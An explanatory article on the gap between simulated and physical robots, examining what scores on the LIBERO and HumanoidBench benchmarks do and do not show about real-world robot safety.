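# The gap between simulated and physical robots, and what simulation benchmarks such as LIBERO and HumanoidBench say about risk

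## What is the gap between simulated and physical robots?

A program that controls a simulated robot well often works less well, or just differently, on a physical robot with real motors and real objects around it. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and real environments the *reality gap*, and the difference between a program's results in each the *performance gap*. Both gaps matter for safety because research groups mostly compare learning robots in simulation, using shared sets of test tasks called benchmarks. Two of the most widely used are LIBERO, for robot arms that handle household objects, and HumanoidBench, for humanoid movement. An error that does no harm in simulation, such as dropping a bottle, can leave broken glass on the floor of a real kitchen.

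### How a robot comes to have a policy

A robot's *policy* is the learned program that controls it, turning what the robot senses, and any instruction, into the next movement. For example, the policy for an arm that must put a bottle in a basket receives a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, then outputs a small displacement of the gripper or a command to close it. Each cycle of observing, deciding and acting is a *turn*. An *episode* is the whole attempt, from the starting position until the bottle is in the basket or time runs out. The *success rate* is the share of episodes that pass a final check that the goal was met.

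Engineers have two main ways of producing a policy. In one, imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded image is close to what the person did. The recordings limit what the policy can learn. If the demonstrator never let the bottle slip, no example shows what to do after a slip.

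Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The arm tries movements, at first more or less at random, and a formula assigns a reward, say 1 when the bottle lands in the basket and 0 otherwise. Training makes the movements that led to reward more likely. This can take millions of attempts, which is one reason it usually happens in simulation. The formula also determines what training ignores. With this formula, knocking over a glass on the way to the basket doesn't reduce the policy's reward.

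A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the basket", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a large model that they or others have already trained on images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations. One turn of a VLA typically yields a short run of movements, which the arm carries out before the next image counts. (In some other systems a language model directs the robot through ready-made commands, and there a turn is one command.)

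### What the simulator computes

A physics simulator represents the arm, the bottle and the table as numbers and moves them forward in steps, typically of a few thousandths of a second, so that one turn of a policy spans many steps. MuJoCo, the physics engine beneath both LIBERO and HumanoidBench, runs through 26 stages per step, which MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, lists in order. From the joint positions the engine computes where every body is and which bodies touch. From the velocities it computes damping, gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. It converts the control signal into motor forces, and then solves for the acceleration in

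$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here M is the inertia of the mechanism, v̇ the acceleration, c the forces due to gravity and motion, and τ the applied forces, including those from the motors. The forces from contact and other constraints are f, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. Once the engine has computed the acceleration, it advances the velocities and positions by one step and repeats the process.

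Most of the difficulty is in f. When the gripper closes on the bottle, the contact forces determine whether the bottle rises with the fingers or slides out, and there is no single agreed way to compute them. MuJoCo allows bodies to press slightly into each other, while a rival family of models treats contact as perfectly hard. MuJoCo's documentation describes both as approximations to physical reality, each with its own weaknesses. In MuJoCo, for example, an object can begin to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. The developers call such effects numerically small and argue that real materials, which are never perfectly hard, do something similar. That defence seems fair, but whether a simulated bottle slips still depends partly on the choice of equations.

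*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), lists cost, speed, repeatability and safety as reasons to test robots in simulation. Physical trials tie up hardware and staff, and someone can get hurt if an arm swings wide. They are also hard to automate, since somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Simulators on graphics processors can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. A fixed set of photographs is enough to test a program that labels images, but not a robot arm, because the arm's own movements determine what its camera shows next.

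Simulated trials can be repeated exactly, unlike physical ones. If a researcher saves a MuJoCo state and reloads it, the next step is identical. MuJoCo guarantees this only within one version of the software on one type of machine, because contact magnifies tiny numerical differences until two runs diverge. Real contact is just as sensitive, and no two real grasps start from quite the same place, so one perfectly repeatable episode is weak evidence of how a robot will perform at a real table. Aljalbout and colleagues find success rates most informative when the tester varies the starting conditions properly.

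### Reality gap and performance gap

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues treats the simulation and the real world as two versions of one decision problem. Each has states (where everything is and how it moves), actions, a rule for how actions change the state, sensors that report the state imperfectly, and a reward. The reality gap is the distance between the two versions. Its two main parts are dynamics, meaning how far the simulator's next state differs from the real one after the same command, and perception, meaning how far the simulated camera image or sensor reading differs from the real one. The survey averages both over situations that occur in the real environment, so errors in states the robot never reaches don't count toward the gap. It traces further differences to motors and to the design of the whole system.

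The performance gap concerns one particular policy, π. With M_s for the simulated environment and M_r for the real one, the survey defines it as

$$G_{\text{perf}}(M_s, M_r, \pi) = \left| J_{M_s}(\pi) - J_{M_r}(\pi) \right|$$

J is the expected return, which is the average total reward the policy would earn per episode in that environment, with later rewards counting somewhat less. If the only reward is a single 1 for getting a bottle into the basket, and later rewards are not discounted, J is the success rate. An arm that succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated episodes and 70 of 100 physical ones would have an estimated performance gap of 0.25.

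This definition suits the study of transfer, but it needs care when the subject is safety. The absolute value removes the direction, so an arm that did 0.25 better on the bench than in simulation would have the same gap as one that did 0.25 worse. More seriously, J measures only what the reward measures. If the reward covers only putting the bottle away, an arm that succeeded 95 times out of 100 in both environments would have a performance gap of zero, even if it occasionally broke a glass in the physical episodes.

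No simulator can copy the world exactly, but the survey notes that successful transfer does not require an exact copy. Suppose the simulator's value for the bottle's friction is off by a fifth. A policy that grips with force to spare and corrects its path from each new image will still get the bottle into the basket. Engineers can train for this tolerance through *domain randomisation*, which means varying friction, mass, lighting and many other properties between simulated episodes so that the real bottle falls within the range the policy has trained on. Accuracy also matters more in some situations than in others. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a physics model that was accurate near the high-reward behaviour gave better control than one with the same accuracy everywhere. In practice, policies trained in simulation have walked four-legged robots over difficult terrain and flown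 racing drones faster than human champions.

Conversely, a small error in the simulator's physics can make the whole task fail on the physical robot. Training favours whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, such as lifting the bottle by an edge to which simulated fingers happen to stick. According to the survey, moving such a policy onto hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and any person nearby. Measuring the performance gap therefore requires running the physical robot, because one cannot infer the gap from the quality of the simulator.

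### The DARPA Robotics Challenge and Doyle's catch

The DARPA Robotics Challenge moved from simulation to physical robots. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the contest from 2012 to 2015 to encourage robots for disaster response, and the first round, in June 2013, was entirely virtual. According to DARPA's *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013), 26 teams from eight countries qualified to steer a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot, through three tasks: driving a utility vehicle, walking over mud and rubble, and connecting a hose and turning a valve. Each team had five runs per task. To imitate a disaster zone, the organisers imposed a half-second communication delay and cut the available data in some runs. The best teams won funding and a physical Atlas. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA VRC Challenge Results* noted that the virtual round opened the contest to people who could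 not otherwise have taken part because of the cost and complexity of the hardware. A statement from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, whose team came second, described the next step, moving to a physical robot, as "the real work".

The hardware trials followed in December 2013, with eight tasks and a maximum of 32 points. IHMC, a Florida institute that had won the virtual round, did best of the Atlas teams with 20. MIT, third in simulation, scored 16, and the WPI team and TRACLabs, second and fourth in simulation, scored 11 each. A team formed by merging the seventh- and ninth-place virtual teams scored 3. The ranking was roughly the same as in simulation, which supports using simulation to pick promising teams. But success in simulation carried over better to some tasks than to others. On the valve task, the top four teams from simulation each scored three or four of the four points. On the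 vehicle task, IHMC and TRACLabs made no attempt, MIT scored nothing, and the WPI team scored one point.

None of this measures a performance gap in the strict sense, because the tasks and the scoring had changed, the teams had worked on their software for another half year, and human operators steered the robots through most of the trials. At the finals in June 2015, IHMC's robot scored eight out of eight, although it fell over while waving to the crowd after completing the tasks.

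Alderson and Doyle (2010) wrote in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The safety researcher David Woods later named this problem Doyle's catch. Real conditions are rarely so ideal, and a system needs a good deal of robustness to get from a demonstration to real use. The 2010 paper is about networks and infrastructure and includes no measurements, so it does not establish how large the gap is for a given robot arm. It does give a useful definition of a complete robustness claim, which must state which property of which system stays the same under which set of *perturbations*. For a robot, perturbations are controlled changes to a test, such as a moved object, a shifted camera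 or a reworded instruction.

### Three shortfalls between a score and safety

For a score on a simulated benchmark, the property is passing the goal check, the system is a simulated robot, and the perturbations are whatever the test tasks happen to vary. Each of these can fall short of what matters to a person standing next to a physical arm.

The test tasks may be too close to the training tasks. If the arm practised with a green bottle to the left of the basket, and the test puts the same bottle a centimetre further over, a high score may reflect little more than a memorised path. If the test instead moved the bottle to the right, or put a cup in front of it, the gripper might close on where the bottle used to be. This failure has nothing to do with the physics, and it would show up inside the simulator if anyone tested for it.

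The simulator may differ from the physical world. A test can be fair, with bottles in many new positions, and still be misleading if every simulated bottle is rigid and dry while the one in the kitchen is wet and half full. The robot's arm reaches the right place and closes its fingers, but the bottle slides out. A few physical trials might expose this problem, but more simulated episodes of the same kind would not.

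The success score may also not record harm. If the task is to put a bottle in a basket, an episode can count as a success even though the robot's forearm pushed a glass off the table or its fingers squeezed hard enough to crack the bottle. Neither better physics nor running the same check on a physical robot fixes this, because the check covers only where the bottle ends up. The success rate also counts all failures the same. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures can be critical in real use.

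These three problems have different remedies. More varied test tasks address overlap with the training tasks, physical trials or a better simulator address the reality gap, and only measuring contacts, forces, falls or breakages addresses the missing record of harm.

That last remedy depends on some terms from safety engineering. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as the moving arm, the glass bottle or the space between the closing fingers. *Harm* is the injury or damage itself. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, for a given exposure of people or equipment. Two arms might each succeed in 95 of 100 episodes, but one fails by stopping early with the bottle upright on the table, while the other drops it from shoulder height. At a thousand bottles a day, each arm fails about fifty times, and the success rate doesn't show whether those failures are delays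 or dropped bottles. Putting the second arm behind a fence sharply reduces the risk to passers-by without changing the policy or its success rate. The fence is a *safeguard*, a protective measure separate from the policy. Speed limits, force limits and emergency stops are also safeguards.

Risk therefore depends on the particular robot, where it works and who is around it, and a benchmark includes none of these. An *acceptance test* accounts for them through trials on the physical robot, at or near its workplace, which decide whether it may go into service. A benchmark can rank twenty policies overnight, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable for this arm, this basket and the people who walk past.

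## What does a high LIBERO score show?

LIBERO is the benchmark researchers most often use to compare policies for robot arms. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The best policies now succeed in about 99% of episodes, but those episodes closely resemble the training demonstrations. A score of 99% therefore mostly shows that a policy can repeat 40 practised tasks from familiar starting positions. Since late 2025, several groups have tested such policies in the same simulator after moving an object, shifting the camera or changing the instruction. Success rates usually drop a lot, although some newer models lose much less.

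### A benchmark for lifelong learning

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns a series of tasks one after another with a single policy and loses access to the data from earlier tasks. For example, a robot might learn to fetch juice from a fridge, then fail at it after learning several other tasks, because the later training has overwritten what it learned about where the juice is or how to open the door. Liu and colleagues scored policies on how quickly they learned each new task and how much they forgot of the old ones.

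The benchmark has 130 tasks, based on descriptions of everyday human activity, in four suites:

- LIBERO-Spatial has ten tasks, and in each the arm puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, so the policy must pick the right one by its location, for example next to the cookie box.
- LIBERO-Object has ten tasks with the same basic movement but a different object each time, such as putting the salad dressing in the basket.
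- LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks with the same objects in the same layout, and only the goal changes. One task is to open a drawer, another to put the bowl on the plate.
- LIBERO-100 mixes all of these differences. Ten of its tasks are longer, such as putting two moka pots on the stove, and form a group of their own called LIBERO-Long.

For every task, human experts steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations with a 3D mouse. To decide whether an episode succeeded, the simulator applies a goal check

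$$g: \mathcal{S} \to \{0, 1\}$$

where S is the set of possible states of the simulation. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold. If the instruction is to open the top drawer and put the bowl in it, g equals 1 once the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. The episode then ends. The conditions cover only what the instruction mentions, so damage along the way doesn't lower the score.

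In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested a policy on LIBERO-Long, giving it an encoding of either the full instruction or a label such as "Task 5". The score for learning new tasks was 0.50 with the labels and between 0.46 and 0.52 with three encodings of the full instruction, which was not a significant difference. The policy only had to distinguish ten tasks, and a numbered label was enough for that.

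### Testing on the training tasks

VLA developers adopted LIBERO's tasks and demonstrations but dropped the lifelong learning. The usual protocol, set out in *DIVA* (2026), uses 40 of the 130 tasks: the Spatial, Object and Goal suites plus LIBERO-Long. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on the demonstrations for one suite or all four, and run 50 episodes of each task, or 2,000 in total. Liu and colleagues had also trained a policy on all of a suite's tasks together, but only as an upper bound for the lifelong learners. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on Spatial and 0.48 on Long.

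This made LIBERO very convenient. Anyone could download the demonstrations, train on them and get a number that was comparable with everyone else's. But it also meant that the policy had practised every task in the test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, make the problem explicit by writing a task as an instruction l, a visual setting W, a set of objects O, their starting positions R₀ and a goal check G. With a prime marking the test version, LIBERO's protocol amounts to

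$$l' = l, \quad W' = W, \quad O' = O, \quad G' = G, \quad R_0' \approx R_0$$

The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in their starting positions, and Zhou and colleagues describe the differences as too small to see. LIBERO's protocol therefore creates the first of the three shortfalls between a score and safety, which is that the test tasks are too close to the training tasks.

Scores rose quickly under these rules. *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 76.5% for OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, but only 53.7% on the Long suite. Two later models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, average 94.4% and 96.7% in the same paper. By June 2026, according to Jiang and colleagues, the best published results from imitation learning were 99.8% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 99.5% on Goal and 98.8% on Long, each from a different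 model. A single model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) averages 99.0% across the four suites, or about 20 failures in 2,000 episodes.

LIBERO scores hardly distinguish between policies that score this high. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models, and all scored between 96.52% and 98.10%. A gain from 98.5% to 98.8% amounts to six episodes. Whether such a gain is statistically significant also depends on which episodes each policy failed, but most papers publish only the average. Jiang and colleagues calculated how large a gain must be to be significant regardless of which episodes were failed. Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO are that large. Others may well be real improvements, but the published averages don't establish that.

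Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a policy that plainly lacks general ability could score highly. They trained a small network of about 90 million parameters, with no language component and no earlier training on robot data, and identified each task to it by number. It scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, far above OpenVLA on every suite. They tuned it separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, which somewhat inflates its scores. Even so, it came within a point of the record on three of the four suites. A high score therefore can't distinguish a capable policy from one that has learned a shortcut, though, as Jiang and colleagues note, this doesn't mean the other high scorers are incapable.

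Policies can handle new starting positions, as long as these come from the same narrow range as those in the test. Jiang and colleagues checked this by generating new positions with LIBERO's own procedure and running 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the policies had not just memorised the test positions.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

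In LIBERO-PRO, from October 2025, Zhou and colleagues went outside that range. They varied the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the background and the task itself. A changed task has a new target or action that still draws on things from the training data. They kept LIBERO's 50 episodes per task and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

Zhou and colleagues report that models with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks fell to nearly zero when objects were moved or the task changed. The exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. When the researchers shifted the target object step by step in another test, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4 units.

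The way the policies failed is as informative as the rates. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. In another test, the arm could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both.

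Some of this behaviour is unsurprising, since no demonstration shows an arm staying still when the object is missing or the instruction makes no sense. It would still be a hazard on a physical robot, because a gripper that closes where a bottle used to be could close on someone's hand.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on rote memory. Jiang and colleagues argue more cautiously that the collapse may reflect weak generalisation rather than memorisation of the test, because LIBERO-PRO's changes take the policy outside its training data. Their own result with fresh starting positions supports this. The distinction makes little practical difference in a kitchen, where objects move. It matters more for the remedy, because a policy that merely cannot go beyond its demonstrations might improve with more varied ones.

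### Seven kinds of perturbation

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test in the same month, varying the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. The finished benchmark has 10,030 perturbed tasks at five levels of difficulty, and developers normally run each task once.

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models in their initial study. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, π0-fast is a variant of π0, and UniVLA comes from another research group.

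| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

A model's score on standard LIBERO is a poor guide to its scores when the test conditions change. UniVLA and π0 are one point apart on standard LIBERO, but with a new starting pose UniVLA succeeds in half its episodes and π0 in about one in fifteen. When the camera is moved, π0-fast does better than OpenVLA-OFT, even though its standard score is more than ten points lower.

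Some of these perturbations are large. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. It is unreasonable to expect a policy that has only used one viewpoint to cope with a 75-degree swing, but a turn of a few degrees is a more realistic test because a knock to the camera mount could cause it. Adding a camera to the arm's wrist can help. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so it keeps a close view of the object when the main camera has shifted.

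Two further experiments show what the policies take from the images. With every camera blacked out, success fell to almost zero, which rules out the possibility that the arm simply replays a fixed path without using its cameras. Fei and colleagues then split the layout changes into two groups. Adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object made a large difference. These policies had apparently learned to ignore clutter and to expect the target in its usual place.

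The language tests are harder to interpret. Rewording the instruction did relatively little damage to most models, which could mean that they handle language well or that they barely use it. Fei and colleagues therefore tried a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and they report a significant drop only on Long. (The lack of a significant drop on Goal is surprising, because its ten tasks share one scene and differ only in the instruction.) They then changed the goal, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero because the arm tended to keep fetching the original item. If the demonstrations in a given scene always fetch the same item, the policy can learn what to do from the image alone, so training does not require it to use the instruction.

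Real workplaces also change in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, 2,000 times for each combination, and measured whether the two interact. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure is negative exactly when

$$s_{11} < \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of ordinary episodes, 76% with dim light and 57% with a shifted camera. Its success rate is then four-fifths of the ordinary rate in dim light and three-fifths with the shifted camera. If the effects were independent, the rate with both changes would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. Fei and colleagues found that actual success rates for such pairs were consistently lower than independence would predict. Tests that change one thing at a time therefore tend to overstate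 how well a policy copes when several things change together.

### Delays, blur and faulty sensors

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the arm's readings of its own position and the commands sent to its motors, as well as the camera images and the instructions. It applied 22 perturbations, each at three strengths, to the 40 standard tasks, with five starting seeds per task. With 200 unperturbed episodes for comparison, each policy ran 13,400 episodes, and the seven policies together ran 93,800.

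Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on the unperturbed tasks and from 39.7% to 62.7% when averaged over all the perturbations. π0.5 did best in both conditions, falling from 97.0% to 62.7%. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tied at 95.0% on the unperturbed tasks but scored 57.4% and 49.7% under perturbation.

Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, leaving the policies with a third of their original success rate on average. Errors in the reported gripper position left them with 39% of it. Delayed commands reduced success for all seven policies, and at the longest delay, five control steps, none kept more than 44.5% of its original rate. Changing the objects' mass and friction had less effect than most other perturbations, with the policies keeping about 70% on average, even though the strongest setting halved or doubled the values.

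LIBERO-MOR also complicates the claim that policies ignore instructions. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its success when Chen and colleagues reworded the instruction, but failed almost every time when they kept the original instruction and added one irrelevant clause. Five of the seven policies handled the same addition far better. So the words of an instruction do affect what OpenVLA-OFT does, even if their meaning has little effect. The cause of the failures may simply be the format of the added text, and Chen and colleagues suggest checking that along with the model's training data.

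Another 2026 benchmark, *LIBERO-RIG*, focuses on the robot's setup. In one of its stronger tests, moving or turning the camera lowered the X-VLA model's score from 97.6% on the Spatial suite to about 20%.

### Varied training data and newer models

Developers can respond by training on the perturbations. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. The model's overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), training on the LIBERO-Plus data raised a newer model's overall success rate from 86.7% to 92.0%, and its success rate under camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%.

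These are real improvements, and an engineer who knows that the camera will get knocked should use this kind of training. However, the same automated process produced both the demonstrations and the test tasks. A policy trained on those demonstrations has practised the kinds of change that LIBERO-Plus tests, much as earlier policies had practised the tasks in LIBERO. A score of 92% is therefore good evidence that the policy can handle those seven kinds of change, but much weaker evidence that it can handle other kinds.

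The models that improved without any LIBERO-Plus training are more telling. The best of these in the 2025 paper, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7% for π0.5, and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%. The best models' failure rate on these tests therefore fell from roughly 30% to 12% in about a year. The *ΔWAM* model still fails nearly seven times as often on these tests as on the standard tasks, where its failure rate is 1.8%, and it scored only 60.9% when the camera moved. The *MachEmbodied-U0* model scored 99.0% on LIBERO but 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus.

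Progress has been uneven, though. The models in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 72.7% and 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. The *Leap-VLA* model scored 80.4% at the easiest level and 53.3% at the hardest.

Results on LIBERO-PRO are even more mixed. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy that handled 93% of reworded instructions but only 18% of moved objects and 21% of changed tasks. *RageVLA* (2026) claims that its model is the most robust so far, scoring 59% on moved objects against 21% for π0.5. It also notes that LIBERO-PRO's release contains two different position tests, only one of which counts toward the public ranking, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

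Some of the best results come from systems that depart from the usual VLA approach. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports success rates mostly between 86% and 100% on individual tasks with swapped positions or changed goals. *ASPIRE* (2026), in which a language model builds a library of robot skills, reached 95% on the changed tasks of the Object suite but 45% on those of the Goal suite, where it never opened the middle drawer.

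Models that reason before acting have so far done less well, even on the standard tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that, after training on LIBERO alone, a vision-language model averaged 74.4% on the standard benchmark at very high reasoning effort, slightly below OpenVLA, and 21.9% at low effort. About a third of its episodes on the Long suite ended because the model reached its limit of 256,000 tokens, the units these models use to process text and images.

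General ability alone doesn't solve the problem either. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) gave seven general-purpose AI agents direct control of the simulated arm. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 45.0 out of 100. It was good at identifying the right object but much less reliable at carrying out harder and longer tasks.

### Still a simulated arm

All of these tests take place inside a simulator, so they reveal overfitting but don't measure the reality gap. LIBERO-MOR comes closest to physical conditions, with its delays, blur and altered friction. But its designers chose the length of the delays and the range of friction, and a real motor or a wet bottle may differ from the simulated one in ways they didn't think to include. Chen and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

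The policy that earned a LIBERO score is also usually different from the one that runs on a physical arm, even when both have the same name. Developers who report a LIBERO result have normally fine-tuned their model on LIBERO's simulated demonstrations, for one simulated arm with its particular cameras. To use the model on a physical arm, they usually fine-tune it again on demonstrations from that arm. Sometimes the underlying model differs too. Feng and colleagues made VLAs faster by having them process only a few points of each image. Their LIBERO results are for π0 and π0.5, but the physical trials they highlight used SmolVLA, a smaller model.

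This limits what can be concluded from low scores as well as high ones. The π0 that succeeded in 6.6% of episodes from new starting poses had trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, so its result doesn't establish that a π0 fine-tuned on a factory's own recordings would do as badly. The lesson about training probably does carry over. If a factory records fifty demonstrations with the camera in one place and the bottle always to the left of the basket, the policy may well come to depend on both, so its engineers should test it with the camera and the bottle moved before they trust it.

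## What does a high HumanoidBench score show?

HumanoidBench is a set of 27 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, from walking to unloading a truck. A high score shows that a learning algorithm can earn a lot of reward on a task after practising it in the same simulator, with exact information about where everything is. The scores are useful for comparing algorithms, but show much less about how a robot will behave. For example, a policy can reach the benchmark's threshold for walking even if the robot falls over in every episode.

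### The robot and its tasks

Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *HumanoidBench* to give researchers a fast, cheap and safe substitute for physical humanoids, which are expensive and fragile. Twelve of the tasks test locomotion, such as running, climbing stairs, clearing hurdles and walking through a maze. The other 15 involve handling objects, often while moving, such as pulling a door open and walking through it, or catching a basketball and throwing it into a basket. Four tasks come in two versions, so the 2024 results cover 31 variants.

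The simulated robot is a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, with a five-fingered Shadow Hand on each arm. Its policy controls 61 actuators (simulated motors), 19 for the body and 42 for the hands. The policy sends new commands 50 times a second. An episode lasts at most 500 or 1,000 of these turns, depending on the task, which is only 10 or 20 seconds of simulated time.

In the published tests, the policy receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, along with the exact positions of the objects that matter for the task. A physical robot would have to estimate those positions from camera images and would sometimes get them wrong. The simulator provides two head cameras and 448 touch sensors, but Sferrazza and colleagues left experiments with them for later. In *HumanoidMimicGen* (Lin, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with nine tasks for the smaller Unitree G1, the policies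 instead rely on images from the robot's own cameras.

The hands are also unrealistic. Sferrazza and colleagues removed the Shadow Hands' bulky forearms to give the robot more human proportions, and they acknowledge that the result is "not currently a realistic model". They expect future robots to have slimmer hands, but until then, a policy trained on this body has learned to balance and reach with a robot that nobody can buy.

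### How falls, collisions and effort affect the score

Where LIBERO has a pass-or-fail goal check, HumanoidBench gives a reward at every turn, and the score is the episode's return, or total reward. For the walking task, the reward at each turn is

$$R = h \times u \times e \times s$$

Here h is 1 if the robot's head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground, u is 1 if its torso is nearly vertical, and s is 1 if it moves forward at 1 metre per second or more. Each falls towards 0 as the robot gets further from meeting that condition. The effort factor, e, is close to 1 when the actuators do little work and never drops below 0.8. The highest possible return is therefore 1,000, and the threshold for success is 700. Sferrazza and colleagues describe their thresholds only as qualitative signs of success.

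A fall ends the walking episode, and the only penalty is losing the reward the robot would have earned in the remaining time. A robot that walked perfectly for 14 of the 20 seconds and then fell would score 700. Because researchers report averages, a policy could also score 700 by walking perfectly in seven episodes out of ten and falling immediately in the other three. These are very different risks for anyone standing nearby, but the average return is the same. In the push and kitchen tasks, the reward doesn't depend on the robot's posture and a fall doesn't end the episode, although a robot on the floor would struggle to finish either task.

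Collisions lower the reward in three tasks: the maze, the hurdles and a walk through a dense forest of thin poles. While the robot is touching a wall, hurdle or pole, it earns a tenth of the usual reward. The reduction is the same for a light brush and a violent impact. On the pole task, a robot that did everything else perfectly could touch poles for a third of the episode, or nearly seven seconds, and still reach the threshold of 700.

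The hurdle task shows how a policy can adapt to such a rule. Sferrazza and colleagues report that the robot learned to run at the required speed but didn't learn to jump. Instead, it found poses that kept it stable when it hit the hurdle, so the episode continued. This still counted as a failure, since the best average return was 126 against a threshold of 700. But the low score doesn't show whether a robot runs into things or stands still.

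Effort affects the score even less. A robot that kept its head up and moved at the right speed while straining every actuator to the limit would still earn at least 0.8 per turn, or 800 in total. The walking reward also has no upper speed limit, although the task description asks for a speed close to 1 metre per second. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a test of scripted walking commands in which the robot moved at about 1.48 metres per second when the command was 1.25. The formula gives full marks for either speed, although the difference could matter to someone walking in front of the robot.

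None of the tasks includes a person, and no reward formula uses the contact forces that the touch sensors could supply. In the room task, for example, the robot earns reward for gathering scattered objects into a smaller area, however roughly it handles them. The scoring could penalise rough handling without any change to the simulated physics.

The tasks also vary little from one episode to the next. The simulator adds random noise to the robot's joint positions at the start, and some tasks change the position of a goal or object. Sferrazza and colleagues' task descriptions include no domain randomisation of mass, friction or motor strength. A HumanoidBench policy is trained and tested with the same physical values, so it can come to depend on them without losing points.

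### Scores since 2024

Sferrazza and colleagues tested four reinforcement learning algorithms, running each for about 48 hours per task. They ran three of them, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and SAC, on the whole benchmark. At least one of the three had an average return above the threshold in only four of the 31 variants: walking, standing, crawling and the easier version of sitting down. None reached the threshold on a manipulation task.

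Part of the difficulty came from the hands. Learning by trial and error is slow with 61 actuators, and the algorithms didn't learn that the fingers don't matter for walking. When Sferrazza and colleagues held the hand commands at zero, the robot learned to walk much faster.

HumanoidBench also reports results from dividing the work between two policies. One policy spent 36 hours learning to move the left hand to any given point, in 32,768 simulations running in parallel. A second policy then learned where to send the hand. With this division, DreamerV3 pushed the box to its target in most episodes, after failing at the task without it. With a similar approach, the robot came closer to picking up a package but still struggled to lift it.

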